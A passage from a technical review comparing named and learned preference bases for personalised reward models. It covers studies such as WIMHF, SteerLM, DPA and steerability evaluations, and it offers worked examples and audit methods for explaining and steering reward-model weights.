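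Movva and colleagues tested whether knowing about this disagreement improves predictions. They fitted one set of weights to the less active annotators, then adjusted only the weight on prose for each more active annotator, using 1 to 16 of that person's conversations. Each adjustment started from the average weight and moved away from it only as far as the person's choices justified. With 16 conversations, the AUC on the person's other conversations rose by up to 1.1%, which was small but statistically significant. With few conversations, choosing those whose responses differed most in their use of prose worked better than choosing at random.

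### Why the two studies disagree

RBD and WIMHF reach different results on the same dataset, but their tests for new annotators differ in almost every other respect:

| | RBD | WIMHF |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators tested | 60, each with at least 50 comparisons | The more active annotators |
| Features | Components learned from choices, using a reward model's embeddings | One described feature, from general text embeddings |
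| What is fitted to each person | Weights on all the learned components | The weight on prose versus lists |
| Data from each person | 5 to 50 comparisons | 1 to 16 conversations |
| Measure | Accuracy | AUC |
| Effect of personal weights | −1.2 to −0.3 points | Up to +1.1% |

The number of weights is probably an important difference. Each extra weight gives the algorithm another way to fit noise, so learning several from five comparisons can easily make predictions worse. WIMHF estimates only one, for prose, which it chose because annotators varied so much on it. It made that choice using the same dataset, which may slightly inflate the result, but the spread for prose was nearly twice that of the next feature.

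AUC and accuracy also measure different things. If a personal weight lowers the predicted probability of a choice from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy stays the same because the model still predicts the same response. AUC can improve, because it depends on how the model ranks all the pairs. So a 1.1% gain in AUC and no gain in accuracy could come from the same people. A conversation can also contain several choices, so 16 conversations may provide as much data as 50 comparisons.

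WIMHF's result makes it likely that Community Alignment contains some useful personal differences, but RBD's result suggests that finding them takes more than giving every annotator a free set of weights. A comparison that ran both methods on the same annotators and held-out choices, and reported both measures, would show how much of the conflict between these results comes from the setup. Movva and colleagues caution that Community Alignment has too little data per annotator to estimate personal weights for many features at once.

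### The comparison that would settle the question

Eldagla and colleagues compare two learned bases, and Movva and colleagues personalise a learned feature that a language model described afterwards, so neither study compares a named basis with a learned one. PrefPalette uses named attributes, but it predicts the votes of whole communities, not of individuals. None of these papers tests named and learned bases of equal size on the same real raters.

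Such a test could start with eight named attribute scores and eight learned components, both computed from the same embeddings. The same algorithm would fit shared and personal weights to each set, with the penalties tuned equally carefully. A third set of eight random directions would show how much any basis gains just from having eight adjustable weights. The raters should judge many of the same pairs.

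The main result should be how much predictions worsen when each person receives someone else's personal weights. Overall accuracy could favour a basis that better captures what everyone agrees on, whereas swapping the weights isolates what the basis has learned about individuals. The test should also include held-out pairs chosen because people disagreed about them, since personal weights add little where nearly everyone prefers the same response.

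## Which basis is easier to audit and to steer?

A developer may want to explain why one response scored higher than another, find preferences that a reward model shouldn't have, or predict the effect of changing a weight. These tasks require different evidence, and a basis that is good for one can be poor for the others.

### Explaining one score

Ana's weight on correctness is four times her weight on brevity, but correctness didn't matter four times as much when she chose A. A is one point more correct than B and two points less brief. Multiplying each difference by its weight gives the contributions:

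- Correctness: 2 × 1 = +2
- Brevity: 0.5 × (−2) = −1

The contributions add up to +1, the difference between the two rewards, and correctness counted for twice as much as brevity in this choice. If the responses had been equally correct, correctness would have contributed nothing, however large its weight.

Contributions are well defined only when we compare two responses. Response A's correctness score of 3 contributes 2 × 3 = 6 to its reward, but if the scale started at 10 instead of 0, the same answer would score 13 and contribute 26. The extra 20 appears in both responses' rewards, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other.

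The arithmetic works equally well in a learned basis. If the learned axes are the sum and difference of correctness and brevity, A minus B is (−1, 3) and Ana's weights are (1.25, 0.75), so the contributions are −1.25 and +2.25, which also add up to +1. Both explanations are exact, but the second is useless to anyone who doesn't know what the axes measure.

A gating network like ArmoRM's makes it harder to generalise from one explanation, because the weights change with the prompt. In the earlier example of a cautious and a blunt response, safety contributes +0.49 and helpfulness −0.12 to the difference on one prompt, compared with +0.07 and −0.36 on the other. A developer can still work out the contributions for any one pair, but no single list of weights describes the model. Average weights can mislead, because safety might count heavily for a few dangerous prompts and hardly at all for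 the rest. The contributions also don't show why the network gave a prompt those weights. To find out, the developer would have to edit the prompt and see how the weights change.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining reward models, needs one direction in embedding space that represents the reward. ArmoRM has none, so by default the library averages the directions of ArmoRM's 19 attributes. This gives every attribute a weight of 1/19 on every prompt, which the gating network may never do.

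The library can also split a reward by parts of the network instead of by attributes. The final embedding is the sum of all the layers' outputs, so the reward is the sum of one contribution from each layer. Nadaf compared each part's contribution with the effect of replacing its output with the one it produced for the other response in the pair. Larger contributions did not generally go with larger effects. Across 64 parts, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork, a reward model that gives a single score, and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork comparison, the last three layers contributed most, but replacing outputs in the first two had the largest effects.

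Nadaf used only one pair of responses for each of three quality dimensions, so the exact correlations mean little. Large effects in the first layers are also unsurprising, because every later layer builds on their output. But Nadaf is right to warn that, in general, a part's contribution to a sum can be very different from its effect on the result.

Ana's contributions don't have this problem, because her correctness and brevity scores enter the sum at the end. Raising the correctness score by 1 and leaving the brevity score alone raises the reward by exactly 2. The problem returns when someone changes the text instead of the scores, because correcting an error may also make the answer longer, and the reward will then change by some other amount.

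### Finding a preference that nobody wanted

If a reward model has a verbosity score and weight, a developer who suspects that it favours long answers can check them. A list of named attributes makes suspicions like this easy to check, but it can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to list.

WIMHF's learned features revealed that LMArena's voters tend to vote against refusals, but Movva and colleagues had to read the response pairs to judge that this preference was unwanted. If the refusals had been unnecessary, reversing those votes, as they did, would have made the reward model worse.

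Directions named in advance also need interpretation. Nadaf derived six directions from contrasting examples, including agreement, confidence and hedging, and added each to the internal state of the Skywork model. All six raised the reward. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so their directions probably share some other feature that raises the reward. Agreement raised it most, which might suggest that the model rewards flattery. In a separate test, however, the model strongly preferred responses that did not flatter the user, though that test had only two pairs and isn't conclusive. A developer relying on the agreement direction alone might well have corrected a fault that the model didn't have.

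### What happens when someone turns a named dial?

Changing a weight has a predictable effect on a fixed set of responses. If Ana's weight on brevity rises from 0.5 to 1, brevity's contribution to her comparison of A and B changes from −1 to −2, and the two responses tie. The effect on a chatbot's behavior is harder to predict, because a new weight changes which responses the chatbot writes, and those responses may differ in many other ways.

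SteerLM, a method from NVIDIA, lets users request ratings on named attributes for a chatbot's responses, such as a verbosity of 1 and a correctness of 4. During training, a model first rates existing responses on these attributes. The chatbot then learns to produce each response from the prompt and that response's ratings.

When Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B this way on HelpSteer and an older dataset, turning up verbosity increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. Turning up complexity had a much smaller effect, raising the reading level from 8.5 to 9.1 US school grades. The reading-level formula uses only the length of words and sentences, so it may understate the change. With complexity set low, the model described gravity as a force that pulls things together, and with it set high, as the curvature of spacetime.

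For each dial, they measured only the quality that dial corresponds to, but another experiment, in which they retrained the model with one attribute left out at a time, gives some idea of what else might change. Perplexity in the table measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, and they treat a lower value as a sign of more coherent text.

| Attribute left out | Factual accuracy | Perplexity | Reading level | Characters |
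|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.561 | 2.88 | 8.66 | 1,193 |
| Correctness | 0.547 | 3.01 | 8.99 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 0.538 | 2.97 | 8.27 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 0.537 | 2.87 | 8.02 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 0.522 | 3.72 | 8.33 | 1,022 |

Leaving complexity or verbosity out of training had the largest effect on that attribute's own measure, as their names suggest. But leaving out verbosity lowered factual accuracy more than leaving out correctness did, and it harmed coherence more than leaving out coherence did. Some of these differences may be noise between training runs, and removing an attribute from training isn't the same as adjusting its setting. Still, I wouldn't assume that the correctness setting mainly controls correctness.

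SteerLM's original training does not check whether a response has the attributes the user requested. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in HelpSteer2 and describe a second version, which generates several responses to each request and trains the chatbot towards those that better match it. SteerLM may also be sensitive to how it is implemented. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), which compares it with a different way of using feedback, reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model and had very high perplexity.

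Users can also request combinations that don't exist. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with maximum helpfulness and almost no words. Their alternative, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), lets the user set weights instead of target levels. The dial is a pair of numbers (v₁, v₂) whose squares add up to 1, and the chatbot tries to maximise

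v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity

Some response always scores highest under this formula, so no setting is impossible. To train the chatbot, the team picked five settings for each prompt, generated 16 responses per setting, and kept the response with the highest reward for each setting. They then trained the chatbot to write that response when its instructions contained the setting. They repeated this four times. Because helpful responses tend to be longer, they used only settings that ignore verbosity or penalize it.

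Suppose the chatbot can write three responses, with these scores for helpfulness and verbosity: X (70, 60), Y (60, 40) and Z (64, 52). At a setting of (1, 0), X wins. At (0.8, −0.6), the rewards are 20 for X, 24 for Y and 20 for Z, so the user gets Y, which is 10 points less helpful than X and 20 points less verbose. Between these settings, X keeps winning until the penalty on verbosity reaches half the weight on helpfulness, and then the choice jumps to Y. No setting in between selects Z, although it is a reasonable compromise. A chatbot with many possible responses will usually change more smoothly, but weights still can't select every response that a user might want.

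When scored by the team's own reward model, DPA offered better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than SteerLM or ordinary preference training. When scored by GPT-4-turbo, it still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with ordinary training. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the two models differ in which responses they rate highly. The chatbot was trained to score well on the reward model, so the GPT-4-turbo result is the better guide to what users would notice. The main evaluation scores only helpfulness and verbosity, so it doesn't show whether correctness changed.

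A more recent method adjusts the chatbot's parameters directly. In *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Erdogan (2026) trained one set of parameter changes for helpfulness and another for verbosity, then added them in different proportions. With ordinary training, helpfulness sometimes collapsed or jumped when the weight on verbosity was set well beyond its normal range. Training the changes on a linear approximation of the model made the trade-off smoother. The test used a model with only 1 billion parameters, 100 prompts, and the reward model from DPA, so the results are subject to that reward model's errors.

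Erdogan also found that the changes for helpfulness and verbosity were nearly at right angles, and interprets this as a sign that the two are separate. But almost any two unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly at right angles, and there was still a trade-off between the two qualities in the outputs.

### Measuring what else moved

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measure side effects in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked chatbots to change the reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length of texts, and measured all four with fixed formulas. They separated two kinds of error. Miscalibration is how far the rewrite overshot or undershot the request, as a share of the requested change. Orthogonality, the side-effect score, is the share of the actual change that was at right angles to the requested change.

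Suppose a user asks for a text to be 0.4 more formal but no harder to read, and the rewrite is 0.3 more formal and 0.3 harder to read. The rewrite's miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Its total movement is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, so its side-effect score is 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71.

The best model tested had a median side-effect score of 0.718, so a typical rewrite moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Telling the models not to change anything else didn't solve this. Generating up to 128 rewrites and keeping the best one helped, which shows that the models could write better responses but didn't reliably do so. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to reduce the errors worked about as well, though side effects remained.

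These models followed written instructions rather than attribute settings they were trained to follow, and newer models may do better. But the measure would work equally well for SteerLM or DPA. A developer could change the setting for one attribute, measure every attribute, and report how much of the total change was in the others.

### Turning a learned dial

Suppose an algorithm has learned two axes, the sum and the difference of correctness and brevity. Ben's weights on them are 0.75 and −0.25, which are equivalent to weights of 0.5 on correctness and 1 on brevity. A developer sees that correct responses score high on the sum axis and raises Ben's weight on it by 0.5, hoping to give him more accurate answers.

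| | Weight on sum | Weight on difference | Weight on correctness | Weight on brevity | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Sum raised by 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| Correctness raised by 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |

Ben's weights on correctness and brevity both rise by 0.5. Response A is more correct but wordier, and the extra weight on brevity hurts it more than the extra weight on correctness helps it, so A becomes less likely to win. To raise the weight on correctness alone, the developer would have to raise the weights on both learned axes by 0.25.

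A learned basis can support the same adjustments as a named one if the attribute lies in the space it covers, but someone has to know which mixture of learned factors to adjust. A written description of the attribute may not be enough to find that mixture. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to find the right mixture of learned features for a new concept by matching the concept's description to the features' descriptions. The result had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 with the mixture they obtained from labelled text, barely above the zero expected for unrelated directions. After they trained a correction on other concepts, the similarity rose to 0.41.

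### Letting people edit the inferences

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) showed a named basis to the people whose preferences it was meant to describe. A language model read pairs of options, wrote reasons someone might choose each one, and condensed the reasons into a list of attributes. It then compared options on each attribute, and a regression found the direction in embedding space that best predicted those judgments. The attributes therefore came from a language model rather than from researchers, but each had a name before anyone fitted a person's weights.

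Two pre-registered experiments covered moral dilemmas, with 450 participants, and films, with 449. Each participant made 20 choices, and the model estimated their weights on ten attributes, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. A third of the participants only made choices. The rest also saw three of the model's inferences after each choice. Some could keep or remove each inference, while others could change it on a five-level scale, which ran from "skip" to "love" for films. The model then estimated weights that fitted the person's choices and stayed close to their edits.

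For example, Ana chose A, which is wordier than B, so the model might infer that she likes long answers. She could delete that inference or correct it to say that she likes brevity, which the model couldn't learn from her choice alone.

The table shows how many percentage points each step added to accuracy on choices the model hadn't seen. The last two columns show how much participants preferred the summary based on their edits to one based on their choices alone. Positive numbers mean they preferred the summary based on their edits.

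| | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Summary preference, dilemmas | Summary preference, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named attributes instead of random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 | – | – |
| Adding keep-or-remove edits | +4.5 | −0.7 | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Adding five-level edits | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

The comparison with PCA is more informative than the one with random directions, since ten random directions capture very little of a 4,096-number embedding. The ten named attributes predicted choices better than the first ten principal components for the dilemmas, and about as well for the films. This is closer to a direct comparison of named and learned bases on the same people than the studies of chatbot responses are. However, the principal components came from the options rather than from anyone's choices, so a basis learned from choices might have done better.

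The edits helped most when the model had few choices to learn from, and helped less as it got more. For films, keep-or-remove edits did not make the predictions more accurate, but participants still clearly preferred the resulting summaries. People may like a description that reflects what they have just said about themselves. The two results also come from different versions of the model, since participants judged summaries that gave their edits a lot of influence, while the accuracy figures use settings that the researchers chose afterwards. Either way, a person's approval of a profile is weak evidence that it predicts their choices.

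### Do people understand the controls?

Small studies suggest that people like both kinds of control. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) turns users' written preferences into sliders and menus. Of its 12 participants, 11 preferred sliders for qualities that vary by degree, such as warmth and formality. But participants needed practice to learn how much a slider would change the text, especially when the extremes were hard to imagine. Five edited the prompt because no control covered what they wanted.

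*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) tested learned sliders. The program generates several drafts for a prompt, uses PCA to find the main ways the model's internal states differ, and has a language model label each direction. The 16 participants reported less effort and frustration with the sliders than with written instructions alone, and felt about equally successful. Fifteen said they wouldn't have thought to ask for the same changes. The main attraction of a learned control is that people can recognise a quality they wouldn't have named.

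Mallavarapu and Gu warn that the sliders may be mislabeled or change several qualities at once. They therefore show example text for each end of a slider and highlight what changed in the draft. Both measures seem wise for named sliders too. Neither set of results shows that people can predict what a slider will do before they move it. A better test would be to show participants a draft and a new setting, then ask them to pick the resulting text from several candidates. Running this test with named and learned sliders on the same drafts would show which kind people understand better.

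### A practical audit

For a named basis, a developer can start by editing one attribute of a response while trying to hold the others fixed, and recording how every score changes. The edit can distort the result. Suppose a language model shortens a long answer and also polishes its prose. If length is worth 1 point of reward and polish is worth 0.5, the short version scores only 0.5 lower, and length looks half as important as it is. *RATE* (2024) corrects for this by rewriting the short version back into a long one and comparing the two rewrites. If both have the same polish, the difference is the full 1 point. Single and double rewrites gave significantly different estimates for length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment.

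The developer should then change one weight, generate new responses, and measure every attribute, including a few that aren't on the list. This tests the chatbot as well as the reward model. Retraining on a different sample of raters shows whether the results are stable. Because the attributes are named, the developer can compare each one's scores between runs. But the weights on closely correlated attributes may change a lot even when the rewards hardly do, so the developer should compare the rewards too.

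Finally, a developer can check whether the list leaves anything out. HelpSteer's four specific attributes leave 27% of the variance in helpfulness unexplained, so predictions based on them are typically off by about half a point on its scale from 0 to 4. A developer could train a model to predict these errors from the embeddings. If it succeeds on new responses, the errors aren't just noise, and reading the responses with the largest errors may suggest a missing attribute. The list may also be complete, with the errors arising because a weighted sum is too simple.

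The share of variation between responses that a list covers is a poorer guide. The 15 attributes that Wojtowicz and colleagues found for chatbot responses account for only 6% of the variance in embeddings. But they measured this on pairs drawn at random from the whole collection, so much of the remaining variance may come from differences in topic, which a list of preference attributes doesn't need to cover.

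With a learned basis, the developer can use the same edits to find which mixture of axes to adjust. After retraining, the developer should compare quantities that don't depend on the choice of axes, such as the rewards for the same pairs of responses, and check any labels on the controls separately.

A developer can find what a learned basis leaves out by comparing predictions made from its features with those of a reward model that isn't limited to those features. WIMHF's features achieved most of that model's improvement over guessing on LMArena but less than a third of it on HH-RLHF. A developer who examined all 32 features for HH-RLHF and found nothing wrong would therefore still have missed most of what the reward model learned.
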